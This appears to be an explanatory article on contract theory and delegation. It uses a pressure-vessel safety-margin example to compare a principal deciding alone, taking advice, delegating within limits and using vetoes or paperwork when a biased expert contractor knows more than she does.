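# Delegation or contractual control: who should decide on safety when the other party knows more

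## The problem of an expert who cannot be checked

In economics, an agency relationship exists when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some area of decision. Stephen Ross, who gave an early formal definition in 1973, found such relationships almost everywhere, including between employer and employee and between the state and the people it governs. When the agent also knows more than the principal, the two have to settle who decides. The principal can delegate the choice to the agent, with or without limits, or use contractual control, writing enforceable terms that fix what the agent must do, achieve or avoid. Contract theory and game theory study when each arrangement serves the principal better. Safety decisions are difficult under either arrangement because clients, owners and regulators often depend on judgements that only a specialist can make well, and may not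 learn whether a judgement was good until something breaks.

In a simple example, the owner of a chemical plant needs a pressure vessel, a closed steel tank whose contents push outward with great force. Someone has to set its safety margin, y, the strength the vessel has beyond its expected load. The right margin, s, depends on the steel, the welds and how the plant will run. The owner's engineering contractor knows s, but the owner knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1.

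The owner's loss is (y − s)². If y falls short of s, the vessel is too weak, and if y exceeds s, she has bought strength she did not need. Treating the two errors as equally bad is unrealistic for safety, but it keeps the algebra short. The contractor bears part of the cost of extra margin, so it prefers y = s − b, and its loss grows with the square of the distance from that point. The bias b is the gap between the decision the contractor prefers and the one the owner would prefer if she knew what the contractor knows. When the vessel needs more margin, the contractor wants more too, but always b less than the owner would want.

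The owner is the principal and the contractor is the agent. The state, s, is the fact on which the right decision depends. Whoever holds the decision right sets y. *Incomplete Contracts* (Jean Tirole, 1999) defines a decision right as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set, so the owner can compromise by letting the contractor choose y but ruling out some values.

The problem arises only when the contractor is biased and the owner does not know s. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook draft, call conflicting objectives and decentralised information the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. If b were zero, the owner could ask the contractor for s and believe the answer. If she knew s herself, she could order y = s and measure the result, whatever the contractor wanted. Decentralised information tends to come with expertise. Laffont and Martimort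 quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1968 remark about agents hired for special knowledge: "the principal can never hope to completely check the agent's performance."

### Hidden action and hidden information

Arrow (1984) later divided agency problems into two types in *The Economics of Agency*. In the first, hidden action, the principal cannot see something the agent does that affects her, usually how much effort he makes. The contractor's engineers might analyse the stresses around every weld or copy the calculation from an earlier job, and the drawings could look much the same. Chance must also affect the outcome, or the principal could infer the action from it. A vessel can crack despite careful design or run for decades despite careless design. Arrow's standard case is the physician, whose patient cannot check whether the treatment was as diligent as it could have been.

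In a hidden-information problem, the principal may see the action but not know whether it was the right one. Suppose the contractor recommends a margin of 0.4 for the wall of a vessel. The owner can have a surveyor measure the wall to a fraction of a millimetre and confirm that the vessel has that margin, but she cannot tell whether it needed 0.6. Arrow's example is a planned economy, where factories know their own capacity and the planners do not, so a factory that understates what it can produce gets an easier target. A contractor who understates s has a similar motive. The older literature calls hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection", insurance terms that Arrow thought fitted only special cases.

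A principal who can vary what she pays can often draw out hidden information, but doing so costs her money in two ways. Arrow's example is a public utility that cannot tell high demanders from low ones. Let V_H(x) and V_L(x) be the surplus, over the cost of supply, that each kind of customer gets from x units, and let x_L be the amount that maximises V_L. If the utility could recognise its customers, it would sell each low demander x_L at a markup of V_L(x_L), which takes the whole surplus. It would likewise sell each high demander the amount that maximises V_H and take the whole surplus. The first cost arises because a high demander who poses as a low one keeps V_H(x_L) − V_L(x_L), so the utility must leave him at least that much if he is to buy the larger package.

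The second comes from the utility's response, which is to shrink the small package a little, to x_L − dx. Because V_L is flat at its peak, the cut loses the utility only an amount of order dx² on each low demander. The cut also makes posing as a low demander less attractive to high demanders by an amount of order dx, which the utility can add to their bill. For a small enough dx, the gain always exceeds the loss, so a profit-seeking utility deliberately sells low demanders the wrong quantity. Arrow thinks this result is very general, and that the best incentive scheme under hidden information typically distorts the decision at all but one point. An owner who tried to pay her contractor to reveal s truthfully would face a similar trade-off between overpaying and accepting some margins she knows are wrong.

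Expert work often mixes the two types. In *Principal and expert agent*, Malcomson studies an agent whose action produces information that nobody else can directly verify, and who then uses it to make a risky decision. A real contractor is in this position because it has to pay for tests and analysis before it knows anything about s. The margin example skips that stage and starts with a contractor that already knows s.

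### What the parties can see and what a court can establish

A fact is observable if the parties can see it. It is verifiable if one of them can prove it to a court or some other enforcer, which is much harder. Suppose the owner's inspector watches a welder skip the preheating that thick steel needs. The owner and the contractor now both know, but unless somebody logged the temperature, a judge hears only one person's word against another's. The thickness of the finished wall, by contrast, is both observable and verifiable, because any competent surveyor can measure it again.

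The state can move from one category to another over time. At the start, only the contractor knows s. After ten years of service, the owner may also know it from the way the vessel has aged, but still be unable to prove it. Laffont and Martimort treat this as a third kind of information problem, separate from hidden action and hidden knowledge, in which both parties come to share the same information but no third party can observe it.

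*Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, gives three reasons why a contract may be unable to tie payment to an action. The principal may not observe the action. She may observe it but have been unable to describe it fully in advance. Or she may have done both, but the court cannot verify what the agent did. "Sound engineering judgement" is an example of the second problem, because another engineer may recognise it on sight but nobody can define it precisely enough to settle a dispute.

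Courts are also less able to enforce contracts than the basic models assume. Laffont and Martimort assume a benevolent court that enforces the contract and imposes penalties. They warn that this assumption seems harmless only because nobody in the models breaks the contract, which leaves the court with nothing to do. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, objects that parties spend substantial resources on legal enforcement and that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did. Tirole adds that judges may lack the background to understand what the parties tell them. This is close to the normal case when the dispute is about a technical safety margin. A judge who must decide whether 0.4 was enough needs her own expert and, like the owner, cannot check what that expert tells her.

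### Four things that may be beyond checking

So far the owner has not known s, or perhaps how hard the contractor worked. She may also be unable to tell whether the contractor is any good. And she may not know all the ways a pressure vessel can fail, in which case she does not know everything a good contractor should look for.

Standard agency theory is designed to deal with the state and the effort, and it covers competence only partly. Arrow lists ability beside effort among the things that an employer finds hard to observe, and it is easy to model agents with different abilities or costs. But the agent in such a model knows its own type, and the principal worries about whether it will act on what it knows. Neither the usual set-up nor the margin example allows for a contractor who sincerely believes that s is 0.3 when it is 0.7.

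The theory assumes that the possible failures are already known. Tirole says explicitly that the standard approach puts no limit on the parties' ability to foresee contingencies, write contracts about them and enforce those contracts. Arrow's hidden-action model requires such foresight because the principal sets a fee for every outcome and predicts how the agent will respond. To do either, she must know what the outcomes are and how the agent's action changes their probabilities. Economists use the term unawareness for the condition of never having thought of a possibility, and someone who is unaware of a possibility cannot attach a fee or a penalty to it.

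The differences matter because each problem needs a different remedy. A bonus may get the contractor's engineers to work harder, but if they do not know metallurgy, they still will not learn it by the delivery date. An audit of s works only if the auditor knows what to measure.

### The choices open to the owner

She can decide alone. She needs only the decision right and a contractor who builds to her figure. But y then cannot respond to s, so she does tolerably well only if the range of plausible states is narrow or mistakes do little harm.

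The client can keep the decision and ask the contractor for advice. The contractor can say anything without penalty, and by assumption she cannot test what it says, so advice works only to the extent that their interests align. It also works only if the contractor expects her to listen.

Delegation within limits lets the contractor choose y from a delegation set, the list or range of values that the owner allows, such as anything above a stated minimum. The owner must be able to verify y to enforce the limits, but she does not need to verify s. She must also not interfere with the decision once she has delegated it. To set sensible limits, she needs some idea of which way the contractor is biased and by how much.

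If she prefers contractual control, she can specify actions in the contract, such as a wall thickness, a grade of steel or a procedure for each weld. She must be able to describe these actions beforehand and prove afterwards whether they were taken, and somebody on her side must know the right action when the contract is signed. The right y depends on s, which she does not know, so fixing y in the contract amounts to deciding alone. A term that made y depend on s would do better, but Maskin, in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, reports that one of the main explanations for gaps in contracts is that the enforcer may be unable to ascertain the state. Arrow also thinks that the costs of stating a complicated contract, understanding it and verifying which of its terms apply push people towards simple contracts.

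If the contract sets terms on outcomes, the owner does not need to know the right action. The owner pays for a vessel that runs safely and charges the contractor for one that does not. In the extreme version, which the Academy's paper calls a franchise contract, the agent pays a fixed fee and takes all the remaining gains and losses. An agent that is indifferent to risk and rich enough to absorb the losses then makes the right decision out of self-interest, and its private knowledge is no longer a problem. Arrow points out that this can fail because everybody dislikes risks that are large compared with their wealth, and an engineering firm's wealth may be small compared with the damage from a ruptured vessel. Outcome terms also need an outcome that arrives in time, that a court can verify, and that reflects the agent's choices more than its luck.

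Finally, she can pay for checks. Harris and Raviv (1979) describe an analysis by Robert Townsend in which one party can obtain the other's exact information at some cost, and they place it between the extremes of full observation and none. A check needs a method that reveals the state, someone competent and independent to carry it out, and a cost below the value of what it prevents. It need not be perfect. Under Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, as the Academy's paper explains it, an extra signal is worth using in the agent's pay whenever it adds information about the agent's action beyond what the outcome provides.

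In practice people mix delegation with contractual control, and they rely on contract terms less than the theory suggests. Arrow, an economist writing in the 1980s, thought that physician and patient fit the agency model almost perfectly, yet physicians' fees did not depend on results. Malpractice liability made physicians answer for results to a small extent, but it required special kinds of evidence and did not cover ordinary slackness. He attributed much of the remaining discipline to professional ethics, formal punishment and reputation. He offered no data for this, but it is consistent with the difficulty of proving to a court what an expert should have done.

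### Opaque failure

An opaque failure is one that the principal cannot detect by ordinary inspection or testing before the harm occurs. Vessels that hold hot hydrogen at high pressure can fail this way. Hydrogen enters the steel and reacts with the carbon there to form methane, which is trapped and opens tiny fissures inside the wall. The wall loses strength without losing thickness. A new vessel passes its water-pressure test because the damage has not started. Years later, an inspector with a thickness gauge finds a full wall and a clean surface. A specialist who suspects this kind of attack and brings more sensitive ultrasonic equipment to the right spot may find it, but the owner's routine inspection probably will not.

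The definition refers to what the principal can detect but leaves open what the agent knows. The contractor may have known from the start that the steel was a poor choice for hydrogen service. That is hidden information, and the owner might have drawn it out with better terms or a pointed question. The contractor may instead have skipped the analysis that would have revealed the problem, which is hidden action. Or it may never have heard of the mechanism, in which case the owner would have learned nothing, whatever incentive she offered.

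## Deciding alone, asking for advice, or delegating within limits

In the classic models of delegation, an agent knows the right decision but prefers a different one, and payments can't depend on what the agent chooses. In the margin example, the owner can therefore decide only who picks the margin y and from which values. As before, the right margin s is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the owner loses (y − s)², and the contractor wants y = s − b.

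If the owner decides alone, she picks one margin, y, for every vessel. Her average loss is then 1/12 + (y − 1/2)². The first term is the variance of s, which no fixed margin can reduce, and the second is the added loss from setting y above or below 1/2. She does best with y = 1/2, which leaves a loss of 1/12, or about 0.0833.

Under full delegation the contractor builds a margin of s − b, so the owner loses b² whatever the state. With b = 0.1 she loses 0.0100, about an eighth of what she loses deciding alone. Full delegation is worse than deciding alone once b exceeds about 0.289, where b² passes 1/12. When s is smaller than b, the contractor picks a negative margin, which the owner would not want at any value of s because it makes the vessel too weak for its expected load.

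### Why a biased expert speaks in ranges

The owner could instead ask the contractor for s and then choose y herself. Economists call such free and untestable advice cheap talk. Suppose b = 0.1 and s = 0.7. If she believed any number the contractor gave her, it would report 0.6 and get the margin it wants. But she knows b, so she would add 0.1 to every report, and the contractor would respond by reporting 0.5. Precise advice breaks down because the contractor understates s by more each time she corrects for it.

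Vague advice can still be credible. Suppose the contractor says only "low" or "high", and the owner takes these to mean that s is below or above 0.5, so she builds 0.25 or 0.75. A contractor with s = 0.55 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so it says "low", as it does for every s up to 0.6. Once the owner realises this, she builds 0.3 or 0.8 instead, and the contractor then switches to "high" at 0.65. The adjustments shrink until the switching point settles at 0.7, where neither side can gain by changing what it does. "Low" now produces 0.35 and "high" produces 0.85, and a contractor with s = 0.7, which wants 0.6, is indifferent between them.

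Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that this pattern is general. Under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

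*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) sets out the version with a constant bias, b. The agent in that model wants too much where the contractor wants too little, so the margin example is its mirror image. Suppose one range ends and the next begins at a, and the owner builds margins y₁ for the lower range and y₂ for the higher. The contractor must be indifferent between the two margins at a, which requires a − b = (y₁ + y₂)/2. Since the owner always builds the midpoint of the range she hears, each range is 4b shorter than the one below it. A contractor that asks for a high margin is speaking against its own interest, so it can be fairly precise and still be credible, while its low recommendations are suspect and therefore vague.

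With N ranges, the shortest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). That has to be positive, so N ranges are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A range of length L adds L³/12 to the owner's average loss, and summing over all the ranges gives

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose with N equal ranges, and the second is the extra loss because the ranges are unequal. At b = 0.1 she can get at most two ranges, and her loss is then 1/48 + 0.01 = 0.0308. From b = 1/4 upwards there is only one range, so the advice tells her nothing and her loss is again 0.0833. Even at a small bias, the advice conveys nothing if the contractor expects her to ignore it.

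This also hurts the contractor. At b = 0.1, its average loss from the two-range conversation is 0.0408, compared with only 0.0100 if it could bind itself to tell the truth.

### Setting a floor

Now let the owner allow any margin of at least f. The contractor builds f whenever it would like less than that, which is when s < f + b, and otherwise builds s − b. Her average loss is

(f³ + b³)/3 + b²(1 − f − b),

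where the first term comes from the vessels built to the floor and the second from the rest. The derivative with respect to f is f² − b², so the best floor is f = b, and it leaves a loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

A floor of b binds for every s below 2b, and the average s in that group is b. When the floor binds, the owner therefore gets the margin she would have chosen knowing only that s was below 2b. When s is higher, she accepts a margin that is b too low in exchange for the contractor's knowledge. A cap would have no effect because the contractor never wants to overbuild, but an owner whose contractor profits from heavier vessels would need a cap instead of a floor.

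The owner's average losses are as follows.

| Bias b | Deciding alone | Advice | Full delegation | Best floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At b = 0.3, full delegation is the worst of the four options, but delegation with a floor makes the loss about a third smaller than when the owner decides alone. So an owner who thinks her contractor is too biased to choose freely may still be wrong to take the whole decision away. The floor stops helping only when b reaches 1/2. The floor is then also 1/2, and the contractor never wants to exceed it, so the owner is in effect deciding alone.

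These figures treat a weak vessel and an overbuilt one as equally bad. If weakness is k times as bad, the same calculation puts the best floor at b√k. With b = 0.1 and k = 9, the floor rises to 0.3 and the owner's loss is 0.066. The loss is 0.090 under full delegation and 0.1875 under the best fixed margin, which is now 0.75. Some delegation is therefore still best when the loss is fairly lopsided, but not when k is large enough. At k = 81 the best floor reaches 0.9, and the contractor, which never wants more than 0.9, always chooses the floor.

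### When a single range is the best limit

Instead of setting a floor, the owner could permit any collection of margins, such as 0.2, 0.5 and anything above 0.7. In 1977, Bengt Holmström posed the general problem of choosing which decisions to permit. As Alonso and Matouschek recount, he proved that a best delegation set exists but looked only at single ranges and did not work out which was best. He also pointed out that delegating is equivalent to asking for information and promising to act on it in a particular way. That promise accounts for the gap between advice and delegation in the table, because an owner who only listens will correct for the contractor's bias, and the contractor will expect her to.

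Melumad and Shibano solved the problem in 1991 for equally likely states and quadratic losses. With a constant bias, the answer is the single range found above. Alonso and Matouschek extended the result to other distributions. Let g(s) be the density of s, which is high at values of s that many vessels share. In the margin example, their result is that a floor is the best possible limit if, at every s, g(s) is greater than b times the slope of g. This always holds when the density falls as s rises, so a floor suits a plant where most vessels need little extra strength and a few need a lot.

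If the inequality fails everywhere, the owner should ignore the contractor and set a single margin. This happens only if demanding vessels are far more common than undemanding ones. If the density grows exponentially, an owner facing a bias of 0.1 should stop delegating only when the density is about 22,000 times as high at s = 1 as at s = 0. For a bias of 0.3, a ratio of about 28 is enough.

The bias may also vary with the state. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that a single range is still best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned, but can fail to be when the agent responds too little to what it knows. For example, a contractor that likes its standard design might want a margin of 0.4 + 0.2s, which runs only from 0.4 to 0.6. If the contractor is left free, the owner's average loss is 0.0533, and a floor or a cap does not reduce it. If she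 permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the contractor can no longer choose a margin in the middle. It picks 0.75 whenever s is above 0.5, and her average loss falls to 0.0208.

Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, see the same logic in American jury instructions. Many people believe that juries are too keen to reach a verdict and will settle on a lesser charge when the evidence on the serious one is unclear. Judges therefore tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. Theorists understand such gaps between permitted options less well than they do floors and caps. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, give general conditions under which the principal does best by permitting a list of separate options, or a mixture of separate options and ranges.

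### Delegation against advice, and the trouble with a veto

In the margin example, full delegation beats advice whenever the advice conveys any information. With two or more ranges, the second term of the advice formula is at least b², which equals the whole loss under full delegation, and the first term adds to it. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that the principal prefers delegating to communicating as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Under advice, she sets margins that are right on average but based on imprecise information, whereas delegation uses everything the contractor knows and misses by a constant b. The imprecision shrinks slowly as the parties' interests converge. At b = 0.01, advice can distinguish up to seven ranges, but she still loses 0.0033, about 33 times her loss under full delegation.

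Dessein also found cases in which the principal does best to hand control to an intermediary. When b = 0.25, the owner loses 0.0625 under full delegation, and advice is useless. A project manager with a bias of 0.21 is close enough to the contractor to get advice that distinguishes four ranges, so giving the manager control reduces the owner's loss to 0.0573. A floor would reduce it further, to 0.0417, but she may not be able to enforce one.

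Dessein concludes that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, though few owners would hand over a safety decision without one. To see how a veto can hurt the owner, suppose the contractor proposes a margin and the owner either accepts it or falls back on a standard vessel with a margin of 0.5. The bias is 0.1. If the contractor always proposed its preferred margin, s − 0.1, the owner could work out s and would reject the proposal whenever the standard vessel's margin was closer to s, that is, for s between 0.4 and 0.6. But a contractor with s a little above 0.4 wants about 0.3, and to avoid ending up with 0.5 it would pass its vessel off as a less demanding one.

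In one equilibrium of this game, the contractor proposes 0.1 for every s between 0.2 and 0.4. The owner cannot tell these cases apart and accepts. When s is between 0.4 and 0.6, she gets the standard vessel, and for all other values the contractor gets the vessel it most prefers. Her average loss is 0.0153, about 50% more than with no veto, and a vessel that needs a margin of 0.4 can end up with 0.1.

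How well a veto works depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. If the fallback is 0.1, the owner rejects every proposal below it, and the veto works exactly like the best floor, with a loss of 0.0087. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites a similar general result by Mylovanov, that a veto can achieve the best available outcome if the default is chosen carefully. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) disputes Dessein's conclusion on other grounds. In Marino's model, the veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the agent drop bad projects it would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are likely enough. The case for a veto is stronger when the owner mainly wants to block proposals that should never go ahead than when the owner wants each margin set correctly.

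### Yes-or-no approvals

Many safety decisions are yes-or-no approvals. Garfagnini and colleagues study a principal who must accept or reject a project that is either good or bad, relying on advice from an agent who leans towards acceptance. In this setting, asking for advice can be as good as delegating.

Suppose the owner must decide whether to put a finished vessel into service, and good and bad vessels are equally common. She gains 1 if a vessel in service is good and loses 2 if it is bad. The contractor has the same stakes, except that it gains an extra 1 if she approves a vessel that turns out good. The contractor has seen a test score t between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the vessel is good. High and low scores are equally common. If the owner could see the score, she would approve above 2/3. The contractor would approve above 1/2, and it recommends approval whenever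 the score is above that level.

When the owner hears "yes", she knows only that the score is above 1/2. Three-quarters of such vessels are good, so approving earns her 0.25 on average, and she follows the advice. She also follows a "no", so the result is the same as if she had delegated. She would like to reject vessels scoring between 1/2 and 2/3 but cannot identify them, and a yes-or-no choice does not let her adjust the advice slightly. In the original margin problem she could always add a little, and the contractor's reports were vague because she was expected to do so.

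If the contractor's extra gain is above 3, it recommends approval so readily that the owner does better by rejecting every vessel. Advice then beats delegation because she can ignore it. For approvals, therefore, advice is never worse than delegation, and Garfagnini and colleagues find that it is strictly better when the principal has her own information, such as an inspection report.

The paper also finds that advice and delegation both work better than a rule requiring both parties to vote yes. An agent who knows that the project also needs the principal's vote has less reason to be careful with its own. If an organisation adds a second signature to make an approval safer, the first signature is therefore likely to become a less reliable sign that the project is safe.

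### When there are only a few possible states

A real vessel may fall into one of a few service classes, so that s takes only a few values. Suppose s is 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. The owner can permit only those three margins and lose nothing, provided the contractor's bias is below 0.25. Such a contractor will pick the right margin because the next one down is further from what it wants. A contractor with a bias of 0.05 gets the same list as one with a bias of 0.2, so the more trustworthy contractor gets no extra freedom.

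In the continuous model, any fall in the bias lowers the floor and widens the contractor's choice. Anesi and Seidmann show that with finitely many states, a small change in bias usually shifts the permitted decisions without changing their number. At b = 0.3, for example, the best list has moved down to about −0.03, 0.43 and 0.97. The principal removes an option only at certain critical levels of bias. She still prefers a less biased agent, but does not necessarily give it more choice.

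Anesi and Seidmann also found that for intermediate biases the principal can do better with an "amateur", an agent who cannot tell some of the states apart. This holds in the continuous model too. Take b = 0.1, and suppose the contractor's test shows only which quarter of the scale s lies in. The owner permits the four midpoints, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A contractor that knows only that s is between 0.5 and 0.75 would like 0.525, and the nearest permitted margin is 0.625. In every quarter the contractor chooses the correct midpoint, so the owner's average loss is 0.0052, compared with 0.0087 under the best floor for a contractor that knew s exactly. Coarser knowledge helps because the contractor can no longer slightly understate how demanding a vessel is. It has to misreport by a whole quarter or tell the truth. The owner would need to be sure, though, that the contractor was not running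 a finer test in private.

### Paperwork in place of payment

Payments tied to the decision are often impossible or limited, but the principal can usually make some choices more burdensome than others. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) studies the use of required paperwork for this purpose. In one example, a university gives small grants to almost everyone who applies but requires a proposal of a few pages, which deters people who hardly need the money.

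In the margin example, the owner could demand more calculations and signatures for lower proposed margins. If the burden on the contractor equals 2b(1 − y), each reduction in the margin adds just enough work to cancel the bias, and the contractor chooses y = s. But a contractor that foresees the paperwork will want a higher fixed fee before it takes the job. At b = 0.1, the fee has to cover 0.10 for the paperwork and 0.01 for margins the contractor dislikes. Paying for this is better than using the best floor only if the owner cares more than about twelve times as much about errors in the margin as the contractor does.

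The best scheme is usually less drastic. Ambrus and Egorov find that if the decision matters at least as much to the agent as to the principal, she should require no paperwork and just forbid the extreme choices. If it matters more to her, she should require no paperwork for the choices she prefers, and increasing amounts as the agent moves towards the ones it prefers. As her stake grows, the decisions approach those she would make if she knew what the agent knows. A ruptured vessel can cost an owner far more than extra steel costs a contractor, so requiring heavy paperwork for thin safety margins may be sensible even if nobody reads it. The model assumes that paperwork is pure waste, so the argument is stronger if the calculations also reveal mistakes.

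### Authority on loan

So far we have assumed that the owner can keep a promise not to interfere. In many organisations the boss can always overrule a subordinate, so decision rights are "loaned, not owned", a phrase Alonso and Matouschek take from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy. Once the contractor chooses 0.6, an owner who knows that b = 0.1 can infer that s is 0.7 and order 0.7 instead. She gains b² on the current vessel, but no later contractor will reveal s to her.

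Alonso and Matouschek therefore model a principal who deals with a long series of agents. She keeps her promise if the one-time gain from breaking it is smaller than what she would lose by having only advice to rely on afterwards. At b = 0.1 she would gain 0.0100 by overruling and lose 0.0222 on every later vessel, so she will keep to the best floor as long as she values the next vessel at least 31 per cent as much as the current one. At b = 0.3 she must value it at least 75 per cent as much. The best a less patient owner can do is offer a short menu of margins. Everybody in the model learns s at the end of each round, but the owner of a pressure vessel may wait ten years to learn it.

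When a principal deals with the same agent repeatedly, it can use decision-making power as a reward. In *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, Martellini and Menzio (2023) consider a firm that is biased against applicants from one group and a labour market authority that cannot observe applicants' quality. Under the best rule, each time the firm hires from that group, it can expect to keep control of its hiring for longer and face less pressure on its later choices. The authority increases the pressure and moves closer to taking control each time the firm passes over such an applicant.

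By analogy, an owner could give more latitude to a contractor that often chooses high margins. But she cannot distinguish a contractor that is cutting corners from one that has had several undemanding vessels in a row, so she will sometimes punish an honest contractor. In Martellini and Menzio's model, the authority eventually takes over permanently with probability 1, and then hires only from the group the firm disfavours, regardless of the applicants' quality. They note that in earlier models, where a project could be only good or bad, the agent might instead gain permanent freedom.

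### What the owner has to know first

All the calculations above assume that the owner knows b, the values s can take and the probability of each. She needs b to set the floor, interpret the advice and scale the paperwork. She could easily be wrong about b, since a contractor has an incentive to understate its bias.

A wrong guess about b does limited damage in this example. If she sets the floor at 0.1 and the contractor's true bias is 0.3, she loses 0.0633 instead of the 0.0540 she would lose with the right floor. If she sets it at 0.3 and the true bias is 0.1, she loses 0.0153 instead of 0.0087. Uncertainty about the bias can also change which arrangement is best. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a principal whose losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error should offer every agent the same cap, whatever mix of biases she thinks she faces.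 Otherwise she should offer several sets of terms and let each agent choose. Garfagnini and colleagues report a finding by Ottaviani that advice can be better than delegation when the bias is uncertain, which reverses Dessein's ranking. They also cite work by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty, who found no clear ranking, even at small biases, when the agent sees only part of what matters.

Most of these models also take the contractor's knowledge as given and do not let the owner combine a floor with an audit of s. The assumption about the range of s is the hardest to defend in safety work, because an owner without reliable probabilities for s cannot calculate a best floor. An owner who has misjudged b can still learn from experience that her floor is too low.

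## Holding formal authority without the knowledge to use it

How hard a contractor tries to find out the right decision depends partly on who will make it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied this connection in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide, and real authority as effective control over the decision. An owner who has the right to decide but has not studied the question has only formal authority, because she will approve whatever an informed contractor proposes.

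In the model, the two parties choose one project from several that look identical at first, such as rival designs for the pressure vessel. The owner's favourite design is worth B to her, and the contractor's favourite is worth αB to her. The contractor gains C from its own favourite and βC from hers. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the parties' interests agree. Some designs are so bad that neither party would choose a design at random.

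Each party first decides how hard to study the designs. The owner learns everything with probability E, at a cost g_P(E), and otherwise learns nothing. The contractor learns everything with probability e, at a cost g_A(e). If the owner holds formal authority, the expected payoffs are

owner: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

contractor: EβC + (1 − E)eC − g_A(e).

An informed owner picks her own favourite. If only the contractor is informed, it proposes its favourite and she approves, since αB is better than nothing. If she hands over formal authority, the payoffs become

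owner: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)

contractor: eC + (1 − e)EβC − g_A(e).

When the owner has authority and is also informed, she overrules the contractor, so its study is wasted. The contractor therefore studies only until the marginal cost of study, g_A′(e), reaches (1 − E)C. When the contractor has the right to decide, it studies until the marginal cost reaches (1 − βE)C, which is higher. Dessein showed that a veto can make an informed agent distort its proposals, and here the power to overrule also leaves the agent less informed.

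Handing over formal authority pays if

e_dαB + (1 − e_d)E_dB − g_P(E_d) > EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E),

where e_d and E_d are the efforts under delegation. To see how this works, let B = C = 1 and β = 0.8, and let study cost the owner E² and the contractor 0.625e².

| α | Who holds the right | Owner learns (E) | Contractor learns (e) | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Owner | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.541 |
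| 0.8 | Contractor | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.586 |
| 0.5 | Owner | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | Contractor | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.375 |

The owner does better by delegating once α exceeds about 0.55. When α is 0.8, even if she keeps the right to decide, the contractor's first choice goes ahead 43 per cent of the time and hers only 26 per cent. An owner who already knows a lot has less reason to delegate. Aghion and Tirole show that she should keep the right if her chance of being informed is at least α regardless of who holds it.

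### When checking discourages study

Closer supervision can make a contractor less diligent, even though tax inspections make people more honest. Aghion and Tirole explain that in models of monitoring, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong. A welder who skips the preheating knows he is breaking a rule, so he is more careful if an inspector is likely to come. In their own model, the agent has to find out what should be done, and he has less to gain from finding out if someone else will probably decide. Safety work includes both kinds of task, so the same supervisor can improve the welding and discourage the search for new ways a vessel might fail.

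The contractor may also withhold information that would help the owner investigate. It wants her to be better informed only if β, the share of its gain that it keeps when she decides, exceeds e, its own chance of being informed. In the example with α = 0.8, β is 0.8 and e is 0.59, so the contractor would share the information. If β were 0.5, it would withhold it. If the contractor held the decision right, it would have no reason to hide anything, because the owner could not use the information to overrule it.

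An owner can lose real authority without handing over any rights. If she supervises many contractors, she has less time to study each proposal, and if a decision is urgent, she will stop investigating sooner. Yet in Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm does best to give its bosses more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere.

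That conclusion depends on blind approval doing the principal no harm on average. Aghion and Tirole note that full delegation may be a bad idea if the agent could impose very bad decisions. A patient principal might then build a reputation for overruling agents only when their choice would cause her a loss. But she has to recognise those cases, and an owner who has not studied the design can't tell which feature is dangerous.

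### Limits that make the agent study

The owner can design the delegation set so that the contractor is worse off if it stays ignorant, rather than choosing between full control and full delegation. In the margin example with a bias of 0.1, suppose the contractor starts out knowing no more about s than the owner does. If it studies and learns nothing, it will want to build a margin of 0.4, its preferred margin on average.

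Suppose the owner keeps the floor of 0.1 but forbids everything between 0.3 and 0.5. An uninformed contractor is then indifferent between 0.3 and 0.5, and we can assume it picks 0.5, which the owner prefers. The gap adds 0.01 to the contractor's average loss when it is uninformed, but less than 0.001 when it knows s. The value of learning s to the contractor therefore rises from 0.081 to 0.090. The owner's loss from an uninformed contractor falls from 0.0933 to 0.0833, while her loss from an informed one rises only from 0.0087 to 0.0093.

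Ball and Gao (2024) proved in *Benefiting from Bias* that the best delegation set includes a gap of this kind whenever the bias is small enough. If all states are equally likely and the bias is constant, a bias of at most 1/4 is small enough, whatever study costs. Their agent wants decisions that are too high, so their results apply here in mirror image. The best floor is lower than it would be for a contractor that already knew s, because a wider choice makes knowing s more useful.

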